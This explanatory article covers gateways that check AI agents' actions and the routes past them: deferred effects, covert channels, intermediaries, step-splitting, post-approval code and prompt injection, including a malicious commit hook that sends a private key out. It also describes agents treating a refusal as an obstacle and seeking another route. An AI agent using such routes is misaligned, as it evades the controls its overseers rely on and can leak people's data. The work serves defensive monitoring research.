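# Agent actions that bypass a gateway or take effect after its check

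## What does a gateway control, and how can an action miss it?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools, code or messages to complete a task. A gateway is a component outside the agent that allows, refuses or holds the agent's requests before they take effect. An organisation can use it to enforce a rule whatever text the model produces, much as an operating system checks whether a program may open a file before opening it. The idea is more than fifty years old in computer security, but a gateway can still work as designed without preventing the result it was built to prevent. That result may come from code that runs after the gateway has approved it, a scheduled job, information hidden in an innocent-looking message, another agent or a person who acts on request, or a series of steps that each comply with the rules.

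### From the model's output to an effect

A language model cannot act on the world on its own. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns probabilities for the next one, with no side effects and no lasting memory. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns the model into an agent by giving it a task, reading its output, carrying out any action the output requests and feeding the result into the next round.

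A request is usually a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the harness receives a list of available tools with a description of each, and the model picks one and fills in the arguments. The harness then sends the request to a server, which executes it. A gateway adds a check on whether a particular agent may make a particular call, which the protocol doesn't have built in, according to a 2026 Microsoft post about its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit.

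A company might use an AI agent as a records assistant, allowing it to read the customer database, edit code in the shared repository that holds the company's software, and send email to a list of approved addresses, including an outside auditor's. All these requests go through a gateway, under the rule that no customer records may leave the company.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tell the auditor how many accounts the company opened in September. The assistant queries the database, which the gateway allows, and gets the number. The model then produces a tool call containing the name of the email tool, the auditor's address and a sentence with the number in it. Nothing has left the company yet, because the call is only text. The harness passes the call to the gateway, which compares the address with the approved list and searches the message for customer records. The address is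 approved and the message contains no customer records, so the gateway lets the call through. The email tool then sends the message to the auditor using the company's mail credentials.

That delivery is the effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent's own workspace. The tool also returns an output, such as a line confirming that the message went out, which the harness feeds back to the model. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such gateways, distinguishes output from effect because a check can approve an action for its expected output without accounting for what the action does. A company can undo some effects but cannot recall a sent email. Other effects trigger further ones in connected systems. An edit to the repository is an example, since other machines may later build and run the edited code.

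A cautious company also runs the code an agent writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine that limits which files and network addresses the programs inside can reach. The sandbox blocks some routes, and the gateway checks the requests that use the others. Without a sandbox, a script written by the assistant could open its own network connection, and the gateway would never receive a request to check. A sandbox alone wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing the whole database to the auditor, because the company gave it both the database and the email tool. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows an attacker's instructions in this way as a confused deputy, an old term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on somebody else's behalf. The gateway may inspect tool calls as the agent submits them, or it may sit at the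 edge of the sandbox and inspect file and network operations instead.

### What a reference monitor has to be

The usual standard for judging a gateway comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's panel worried most about a user with legitimate access who could write and run their own programs. An agent with a database login and a code editor is in much the same position.

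Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built the answer around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to data, to a device or to another program against a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the records assistant could edit the list of approved addresses, the list would protect nothing.
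- It must always be invoked. An email that reaches the mail server by some path other than the gateway has escaped the check, however good the check is.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson argued that if a designer exempts a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. Programs and machines in this position are called trusted components, because the protection holds only as long as they work as intended. Hempel and colleagues list the monitor, the isolation layer and the host machine as trusted components of their own design. They also have to assume that the model's supplier does not collude with an attacker, since the agent constantly sends it text. The records assistant may have a less obvious trusted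 component. If a build server compiles and runs whatever is in the repository outside the gateway, the protection also depends on that server, even if no one has listed it as trusted.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data, the program had to call the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not be relied on as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Gateways for agents face a similar trade-off, because covering more kinds of action makes a gateway larger and therefore harder to verify.

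In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder presented constant checking as a general design principle, which they called complete mediation. It requires every access to every object to be checked for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also advised suspicion of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For agents, complete mediation means that every access or effect must pass the check.

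Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into the model's instructions satisfy none of Anderson's requirements. Microsoft tested such rules in a red-team benchmark (a test in which people deliberately provoke failures) of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and Microsoft has its own gateway to offer, but a rate well above zero is enough to justify a check outside the model.

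An outside check does not provide complete mediation by itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that isolation has to ensure this. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent frameworks but does not claim to prove that it meets this condition. It leaves that to the operator, who must put the gate at the single point where the framework invokes tools. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway inside an operating system's kernel, claimed to mediate 100% of 123 paths. A rebuilt test later enumerated 59 paths from agent to system, of which 43 were mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. Even a builder who controlled the whole operating system overestimated the gateway's coverage, so an ordinary company should be slow to assume that its own gateway covers everything.

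### Breaking a gateway and missing it

An attacker breaks a gateway by making it stop working as designed, for example by exploiting a programming flaw in it, stealing the keys it uses to sign approvals, or rewriting its list of rules. Escaping the sandbox also counts, since the sandbox is one of the trusted components. The familiar remedies are to fix the flaw, replace the keys, and protect the rules file.

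A gateway can work as built and still miss an action, for example because the action's effect lies outside what the gateway inspects. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found access checks inside individual tools but none around the process as a whole. The file tool's check worked as built but did not cover the shell, the program that runs typed commands, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell.

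An action can also escape control if circumstances change between the gateway's check and the action's effect. Or the gateway may inspect the right thing at the right time but have no rule against it. Meeting all three of Anderson's classical requirements does not prevent this last case. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which ensures that every effect passes the monitor before leaving, from authorisation, which decides which effects to release. Their design guarantees only confinement, under stated assumptions. They measure authorisation by experiment, because a user's intent can rarely be written out in full beforehand.

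A break leaves a fault that someone can find and repair, but after a miss the gateway's log may contain only correct approvals, or no entry at all, and installing the latest security patches will not help. The company has to change what the gateway covers, when it checks actions or what its rules forbid, and any of these changes can prevent some useful work.

### Five routes past a working gateway

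Each route below violates an assumption that a designer can easily make without noticing. The right-hand column applies each route to the records assistant.

| Route | Assumption it defeats | How customer records could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs after approval | The approved code is the whole action | The gateway approves an edit to the repository; a build server runs the edited code, which can reach the database |
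| Deferred effect | The effect happens at the check | The gateway approves a weekly report to one mailing list; an outsider joins the list a month later |
| Covert channel | Only declared channels carry information | The order or timing of ordinary emails to the auditor encodes a customer's details |
| Intermediary | The requester is the actor | A colleague with wider permissions forwards a file because the assistant asked |
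| Splitting | Permitted steps make a permitted whole | Many harmless totals go to the auditor, and together they reveal individual customers |

A deferred effect occurs after the check meant to cover it. A covert channel, often called a side channel, is a path that carries information but was not intended for communication. An intermediary is another agent, program or person that carries out an action at the agent's request. Splitting means reaching a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted.

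The routes can combine, as in an example from Hempel and colleagues. An agent sets up a repository by following an online guide, which tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone records a change in the repository. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the installation looks normal. Later the agent records a change, and the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an attacker. The file the gateway approved was only part of the action, and the harm came after the check. A gateway that must allow or refuse the hook at installation has poor choices, because refusing every such script would block ordinary work.

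Gateway builders often acknowledge these limits. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which accompanies its toolkit, states that the toolkit does not detect when a series of individually allowed actions is malicious as a whole. Errico focuses on the same problem: reading customer data and sending an external email may each be legitimate, but doing one right after the other may be a breach. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees only about those agent effects that pass the monitor, and it does not cover content hidden inside allowed messages.

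Other designs target hidden content directly. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a gateway that sends all outbound text through a single point, where a series of checks can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message. If an enforcing check crashes, the gateway cancels the message. This design is sound for channels that someone has already identified. But Errico's list of threats also includes leakage through log files, debugging traces and the metadata of calls to outside services, and a company may not think of these as outgoing messages.

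### Why an agent would take such a route

An agent can do all of this without intending to deceive anyone. The cause that researchers have studied most is prompt injection, in which someone supplies text that makes the agent follow that person's instructions instead of its user's. The attacker may type the text directly into a conversation or, in the indirect form, plant it in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. For instance, a customer could type an instruction into a free-text field of the database, and the records assistant would read it along with the account details. The attack works because the user's request and the planted text reach the model in the same stream, and the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

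Hempel and colleagues report that attacks of this type succeeded 47.0% of the time against an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for such attacks. They also cite real demonstrations in which text in a repository led a coding assistant to send out private keys, and calendar invitations steered an assistant against its user's wishes. Several of the attacks they survey needed no software flaw and relied only on permissions the agent already had.

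An agent can also end up on one of these routes without an attacker, by pursuing its task too hard. Errico uses the term intent drift for cases where an agent gradually departs from the original request through a series of reasoning steps that each seem plausible. Suppose the records assistant has to get a detailed report to the auditor by noon and the gateway refuses the attachment. If the assistant treats the refusal as one more obstacle, it may look for another way to deliver the same data. Hempel and colleagues note that agents have already reached external systems unrelated to their tasks.

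An action can also bypass the gateway by accident. *Stop Means Stop* describes this as the realistic failure when the operator means well: a programmer calls a tool's underlying function directly and skips the wrapper that contains the check. On the records assistant's team, someone might add an error-reporting service that copies failed database queries, including customer names, to a supplier's server.

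Whether a leak is accidental or deliberate affects the choice of defence more than the damage. An accidental leak usually carries the records in plain form, so a gateway that searches outgoing traffic for customer names has a fair chance of catching it, but that search fails if the agent deliberately encodes the records. For the part of their system that assesses where data came from, Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent may fully obey planted instructions but does not disguise the data it handles. If the agent does disguise the data, they claim only confinement, meaning that the effect must still go through the monitor, which may not recognise what it is releasing.

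## Can a gateway cover code that the agent writes and something else runs?

Coding agents often write a script and then ask to run it. The request may be one line naming a script that contains hundreds of instructions, any of which could delete a file or open a network connection. A gateway's control over those instructions depends on where the company places the check and on whether the code runs during the agent's session or later, perhaps on somebody else's machine.

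### Where to place the check

A tool-call check is the easiest kind to install. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that a programmer can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. Aegis intercepts each tool call before the harness runs it, extracts the text from the arguments and compares it with 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as the names of files that usually hold passwords. It then applies the company's own rules. Aegis can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes for a person to decide.

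In a test by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks came from documented techniques, which Aegis's patterns also describe, so the perfect score means less than it seems to. Yuan and colleagues concede that new variants may get through. They also exclude calls that an agent makes outside the client software they instrumented. Aegis can therefore inspect the call that starts a script, and the script's text if the agent submitted it in an earlier call, but not the requests that the script makes while running.

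Sometimes the call contains no sign of the attack. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool described as checking whether a proposed code change was well formed. The tool did check the change, but it also deleted a system file that stores password data. Its name, arguments and output looked normal. A defence called Drift, which compares each call with a plan of the task, allowed the deletion. Another defence, which submitted each call to the safety classifier Llama Guard, prevented the deletion only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one.

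AgentBouncer checks system calls instead. A system call is a program's request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A script in any programming language has to make one to delete a file. AgentBouncer has the operating system pause each relevant call until the gateway allows it or returns a permission error.

This produces about 28,000 decisions in an average coding task. Having a language model judge all of them would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about 13 dollars per task. A fixed list of 60 permissions settles nearly 97% of the decisions. For instance, it lets every program read the standard system libraries. Stored answers from earlier in the run settle most of the others, and about eight decisions per task reach a language model. The model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation of the call, and judges whether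 the operation is necessary and safe.

The gateway needs an extra component to check network traffic, because the system call shows only a numerical address and the content is usually encrypted. AgentBouncer sends all traffic through a proxy, a relay that decrypts each web request so that the gateway can examine its full address and content.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to carry them out: text planted in the task description, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and a repository containing code that attacks when the agent runs the tests. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%. Without attacks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer as it did unsupervised (72.94% against 71.47%). With the Llama Guard check on tool calls, 11.47%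 of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks.

The developers ran these tests on their own system with a single agent, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere and is less informative than the pattern of failures. Every attack that used a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository got past Drift, because the tool calls contained almost no information it could use to detect them. A third defence, AgentSentinel, monitored operations inside the machine but killed the offending process only afterwards, and 24 attacks still did their full damage. A check on running code therefore has to examine operations inside the machine before each one runs.

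AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute, and roughly a third of a cent in model fees. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded against it consisted of operations that look harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. One group of attacks involved writing malicious commands into a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The language model received the file's name but not the text being written to it, and 5 of the 20 attempts succeeded.

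A boundary monitor checks actions further out, where their effects leave the agent's environment. Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks network requests and changes to the project folder that the agent shares with its user. A tool call and a script produce the same kinds of crossing, so an agent gains nothing by switching from one to the other. KAIROS does not check actions whose effects stay inside the machine. The malicious tool in Joos and Pradel's example could therefore delete the password file there without triggering a check, although the damage would be confined to the virtual machine.

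The delay is only about two milliseconds per operation. A more serious problem is that the monitor has less information about what an operation means. A tool-call check can identify which argument of an email call is the recipient. At the machine's edge, the same action is a web request containing a block of data, so a rule about recipients is hard to write.

| Place of the check | What it can inspect | What it misses | Measured cost |
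|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call (Aegis) | The tool's name and arguments | Whatever a tool or script does once it is running | 8.3 ms per call (median); 1.2% of harmless calls flagged |
| System call (AgentBouncer) | File, program, process and network operations | Harm that no single operation reveals; the text of file writes | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task |
| Machine boundary (KAIROS) | Changes to the shared folder; network requests | Actions inside the machine; the role of each value in a request | 1.9 ms per file operation, 1.2 ms per request; 17.7% more tokens in attack-free runs |

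A company can check actions both at the tool call and at the boundary. Hempel and colleagues regard the two checks as complementary, because the tool-call check can apply detailed rules to declared actions and the boundary check also covers undeclared ones.

### Code that runs after the session

Even a well-placed check can't easily cover code that runs only after the agent has finished. If the records assistant edits the shared repository in the afternoon and the build server runs the edited code overnight, the gateway can check only the file write at the time of the edit.

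The code's input may change between the gateway's check and the time the code runs. An export routine that reads its destination from a settings file might be harmless with the settings in place on the day of the edit, but not after they change. The code may also run with more authority than the agent had. The build server logs into the database with its own password, and a script that runs when a colleague commits a change has the colleague's access rights. The approval may also be out of date by then, which is a separate problem.

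Joos and Pradel acknowledge that an attack step may not appear unsafe to AgentBouncer if it takes effect only after the agent's run. Their example is code that a later automated build executes. Moving the check to another layer of the agent's machine wouldn't help, because the build server is a different machine. A gateway that has to decide before the build runs must work out what the program will do from the text of the code.

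### Why reading the code is not enough

No general procedure can do this reliably. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send out a customer record. Suppose one could. Take any program P with no network access, and write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends one record. The new program sends a record exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

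The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check. The theorem still allows useful checkers that sometimes fail to reach an answer. A company can refuse all code that its checker cannot prove safe, though this means refusing a lot of good code. It can also restrict the agent to a simple language in which every program finishes, which may be fine for database queries but not for most software. People and language models can often judge ordinary code correctly, and the theorem doesn't determine how often they will be wrong. But an attacker can choose code that is unusually hard to judge.

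The machine also does not directly execute the source code that a reviewer reads. A program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions, and the compiler itself can be altered. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, describes a compiler that Thompson altered in this way. Whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user.

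Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this change, so Thompson described a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove both from the source code. A reviewer could read all the source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, but the compiled login program would still accept the secret password.

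Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny protects a user from untrusted code. He used the compiler as his example, but could have used any other program that processes programs. His conclusion is too pessimistic as practical advice, since reviewers do catch bad code, and a note in an annotated edition of his lecture points to a countermeasure in a later doctoral dissertation. But he was right that approving the source is not enough if nobody has checked the tools that build it. If the records assistant can edit the build server's scripts, the company will know little about what will run overnight, even if it approves the assistant's changes to the application.

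The XZ Utils case of 2024 showed the problem in widely used software. XZ Utils is a data compression package that many versions of the Linux operating system include. On 29 March, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained malicious code that might allow unauthorised access to a computer. It told users to go back to an older version. The first of the two versions had come out on 24 February, almost five weeks earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Urgent Secret Backdoor Found in XZ* (2024).

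The Hacker News quotes the Linux distributor Red Hat, which traced the change in the finished library to the build process. The security company NSFOCUS's *XZ Utils Backdoor Vulnerability (CVE-2024-3094) Advisory* adds that the malicious code was in the full download package, and that nobody had yet found it in the version kept in Git, where programmers commonly store and review source code. If so, someone could have carefully reviewed the Git version and still missed the problem.

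A gateway that approves edits in a repository has the same weakness. The company could instead require a check of the finished program after each build, but compiled code is much harder to read, and Rice's theorem still applies to it.

### Holding an effect until more is known

A gateway that can intervene while a program is running can wait until the program tries to send a customer record and stop it then, so it doesn't have to predict everything the program will do. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce this way. They treat a run as a sequence of actions, and the monitor as a machine that receives the program's sequence and passes a possibly different one to the outside world. They require that everything the monitor lets out comply with the rule, and that a program that already complies behave as though the monitor were absent.

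The simplest monitor can only let an action through or halt the program. If the program is free to attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must keep pace with it, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule for which, if a sequence of actions violates it, every continuation of that sequence does too. "No customer records leave the company" is such a rule, because no later action can bring back a record that has left.

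Other rules depend on what happens next. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a market where a customer must pay for any apples taken, either before or after taking them. Suppose a customer takes three apples before paying. If a monitor that can only allow actions or halt the program allows this one, the customer may never pay. If it halts the program, it may turn away someone who was about to pay. An edit automaton, a monitor that can also suppress actions and insert them later, can hold back the taking of the apples until the payment arrives, then release both actions together.

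They prove that this technique can enforce any rule on sequences of actions if a computer can decide whether a finished sequence complies. The monitor suppresses every action until the sequence so far complies, then inserts the actions it held back. But this works only if the delay does no harm. If every action must take effect before the program can continue, as when the program needs an action's result, the monitor can again enforce only safety properties.

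Two later papers describe further limits. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that a monitor with finite memory can enforce only some of these rules. This makes sense because a queue of held actions can outgrow any fixed amount of memory. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) identifies rules that monitors cannot enforce when they can suppress only some actions.

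KAIROS applies the idea to agents. Its monitor uses the trace so far to decide whether to release each effect, refuse it or defer the decision. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as the address of a request or the command to run, came from a source that the company has declared trusted, and whether the destination has clearance for the data. It releases the effect if both checks pass and defers it if either fails. For example, a request carrying public data to an address named in the user's task is released, but the same request to an address that the agent found in an email is deferred.

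The monitor cannot follow a value through the language model, so it compares text. It treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. If the agent rewrites a trusted address in another form, the monitor defers the request. But if the agent rewrites sensitive data, the monitor may fail to recognise it and let it out.

The agent continues to work while a decision is pending. KAIROS applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can use, leaving the real project folder untouched. It holds a deferred network request at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply. This works for a request that changes something elsewhere and returns little more than a confirmation. When a request fetches information, the agent needs the real answer, so KAIROS must decide on the request before sending it.

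A hold ends when the task does, or earlier if the agent attempts another effect that needs holding, makes a request that would change something elsewhere, or is about to send out material based on a stand-in reply. A decision oracle then releases or refuses the held effects, but it cannot allow an effect that the monitor has already refused. The oracle can be a person or another program, and in the experiments it was a separate language model. It receives the user's task, the trace, and the origin of each value. If it fails to give a usable answer, the monitor refuses the effect. The monitor then notifies the agent of the refusal, because it cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory.

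The design provides three guarantees, which hold however badly the agent behaves and however the oracle decides:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These are guarantees of confinement only, so the monitor may still release the wrong effects, and Hempel and colleagues exclude covert channels.

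With this design, KAIROS can delay its decision on the malicious commit hook from the online guide until the script has run. Because it cannot trace the script to a trusted source, it defers the installation and places the script in the agent's private copy of the project. When the agent records a change, the script runs and tries to send out the private key, and the monitor refuses that request. The oracle discards the script because of this attempt, so it never reaches the real repository. If the script had only formatted the code, the oracle could have released it and the user would have lost nothing.

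### What the KAIROS experiments measured

Hempel and colleagues first tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which planted text tries to misdirect the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without a defence. That difference is about two tasks, and they ran each configuration only once, so it does not show that the monitor makes agents better at their work. The fall in attack success is far too large to be explained by chance in a single run. Attack success also fell with two other models, from 28.3% to 1.3% and from 32.3% to 2.4%.

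A strict variant refused everything that the monitor would otherwise have deferred. It stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. The written policy therefore provided the security, while deferral and the oracle together roughly doubled the number of tasks the agent completed. The experiment does not separate the effect of deferral from that of the oracle. An oracle that ruled on every doubtful effect immediately might have recovered much of the lost work, so the benefit of waiting, the main idea behind KAIROS, remains unmeasured.

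The adaptive test used an attacker program that rewrote each planted text over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, against 52.4% without a defence. Hempel and colleagues took the 52.4% from the benchmark's publication rather than measuring it themselves. The agent also used a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1. Because the attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked, they treat 8.8% as a lower bound on what a better-informed attacker could achieve. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

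In the same test, slightly fewer attacks (7.7%) succeeded against Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against a policy. The agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks with Progent as with KAIROS (63.2% against 65.3%). Moving the defence to the machine's edge therefore brought no clear advantage on these attacks.

Holding an effect can keep the agent from finishing its task when later steps depend on that effect. For example, an agent that creates an account and receives a stand-in reply may need the real account number two steps later. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent learns what it has to do as it goes, KAIROS cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. But the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past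 two or more kept 62%. Real coding sessions can run to hundreds of steps, so this loss may matter more in practice than the AgentDojo results suggest.

None of these benchmarks ran real code behind the virtual machine's boundary, which is the biggest gap between the claim and the evidence. Their tools are simulated in memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that converted each simulated tool call into the kind of event the monitor expects. The policy also specified which tools were reversible and which argument contained the destination, information the monitor wouldn't have at a real boundary. The percentages therefore measure the policy, the holding and the oracle, but not how well KAIROS handles a script that hides what it does, even though such scripts are the main reason for placing the monitor at the boundary. Hempel and colleagues say that a benchmark with real system effects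 is still needed to measure attacks built from individually legitimate steps.

AgentBouncer's tests did use real scripts with hidden behaviour, so they are better evidence on how to check running code. But AgentBouncer decides on every operation immediately, so its tests provide no evidence about holding operations.

### When the code runs after the hold

KAIROS catches the malicious script in the commit-hook example because the agent happens to commit a change while the installation is still on hold. If the installation had been the guide's last step, the task would have ended and the oracle would have had to judge a script that had never run. It might well have refused because the script came from an untrusted web page, but it would have been guessing from the script's text and origin, and holding was supposed to improve that kind of decision.

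The hold can also end well before the task ends. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so in a busy session the next doubtful effect may force a decision on the script within a few steps. If the oracle releases it, the script may first run when a colleague records a change on a laptop outside the virtual machine. This breaks none of the three guarantees, because they cover only effects that leave the agent's own environment.

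Longer holds would help in some cases, but a script may do harm only on a particular input or under a particular person's account. A trial run on the agent's machine also lacks the build server's database password and next month's settings.

The company can also check the code where it runs, by putting a second gateway around the build server. This may be easier than controlling the agent. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and relied only on the fixed list of permissions, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. Nobody can list in advance everything a coding agent will need. They suggest that a fixed list may be enough for work that follows a known pattern. A build server does much the same job every night and may not need the customer database. If the company removes that access, the edited code has no records to send when it runs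 there.

A fixed list is somewhat inconvenient for developers, who have to request a change whenever a build needs something new. It would also probably not have caught the XZ Utils compromise, in which the build process altered the package and the danger was to the computers where people later installed it.

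## What happens to a permission when the action takes effect later?

A gateway approves an action based on the facts at the time of the check. Suppose a manager agrees at noon that the records assistant may send a report, the gateway approves the action, and the report goes out at midnight. Before then, the manager may withdraw the permission, or a colleague may rewrite the report. In either case, the gateway's decision was correct when it was made but no longer fits the action that takes place.

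### The gap between check and use

Computer scientists call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In ordinary software it often lasts a fraction of a second. But an agent can read a file, spend several minutes planning and calling other tools, and only then act on what it read, so other people and programs have much more time to change something.

Few researchers have measured the problem in agents. A survey of coding-agent security, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only two papers on it. One found a gap between check and action in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tested for such gaps with 66 realistic tasks. Its three defences were rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and merging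 the tools that check and act. Together they reduced the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8%.

Li and colleagues tried a simple version on their three coding agents. The agent read a file, somebody else edited it, and the agent then wrote its own version back. When a script stood in for the model, only Claude Code's own writing tool refused a write based on an out-of-date read. The writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer edit, and so did the shell under all three agents. When a real model made the decisions, it preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or by adding to the end of it. Careful models can therefore avoid the damage, but a company that relies on this has no check to block the write if a model is careless.

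A permission can go wrong during the gap in three ways:

- Someone withdraws the approval before the effect. The report and its recipient are the same as before, so any check of the report itself still passes.
- The approved object changes, as when an outsider joins the mailing list that receives an approved report.
- The action becomes a standing job, a process or scheduled task that keeps running or recurring after the agent's session ends. It may outlive the session, the agent's credential and the task that justified it, even if nobody withdraws or changes anything.

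### One approval, thirty effects

Suppose an employee asks the records assistant to send the auditor the day's total of new accounts, and gives the assistant access to the database and to email until 17:00. The total isn't final until after midnight, so the assistant asks to create a nightly job on the company's scheduling server that will query the database at 02:00 and email the result. The gateway allows the request because its rules permit scheduled jobs, the address is on the approved list and the query returns only a total. Nobody remembers the job until a colleague finds it 30 nights later and deletes it.

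By then the gateway has made one decision and the auditor has received 30 emails. The first email went out nine hours after the assistant's permission ended, and the other 29 followed.

The assistant's credential did expire on time. A credential is what a program presents to prove its authority, such as a password or an access token. The company's login system stopped accepting the assistant's token at 17:00, so the assistant could make no new requests after that. But the scheduling server starts the job at 02:00, and the job logs in with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account's password works all year because other nightly jobs need it. The job doesn't use the assistant's token, so the token's expiry has no effect on it.

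A boundary monitor around the assistant's sandbox doesn't cover the scheduling server either. The company could disable the service account, but this would stop every other job that uses it.

The approval may also lapse in the other two ways while the job runs. On day 10 the company might end the auditor's contract without anyone connecting that decision to the job. On day 20 a programmer might change the shared query so that it returns customer names along with the total. The last ten emails would then break the rule that no customer records may leave the company, and the gateway's log would still contain a single correct approval.

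### Checking authority when the change becomes permanent

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes moving the decisive check to the last possible moment. A change commits when it becomes permanent, for example when a database saves it or a mail server sends a message. Under commit-time authorization, the service that commits the change must first establish that the change is authorised at that moment. It needs a justification that meets five conditions:

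1. The grant is live. An approval names this exact effect, and nobody has withdrawn it.
2. The premises are current. The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the document that the approver read.
3. The dependencies are ready. Any step that had to come first has finished.
4. The binding is exact. The request matches the approved effect in its target, operation and content.
5. The path is eligible. Nobody has cancelled or replaced the piece of work that produced the request.

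Different systems usually hold these facts. An approval service records grants, a ticket system tracks ticket versions, and the program coordinating the agents monitors which work is still active. Each system signs a claim about its own facts. The agent can pass along the identifier of a justification, but it can't write or alter the claims.

All five conditions must hold for the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket, a record of a request in a support system. An owner gives approval 3 for a change when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but approval 3 remains in force.

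| | Ticket version it covers | In force? | Valid for the ticket now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes | No, the ticket is at version 8 |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, the owner revoked it | No |

A gateway that checks each condition separately first finds a live grant, approval 3. It then looks for a claim about the current version and finds the one that belongs to approval 4. Both claims are genuine and up to date, so the gateway allows the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

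The separate check passes if each condition is met by some justification, even if different conditions rely on different justifications (∀ condition ∃ J). Commit-time authorization is stricter and requires a single justification that meets every condition (∃ J ∀ condition). The service enforces this by rejecting any set of claims unless they all carry the same justification's identifier. Santos-Grueiro found this mixing of approvals only in cases constructed for the purpose, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

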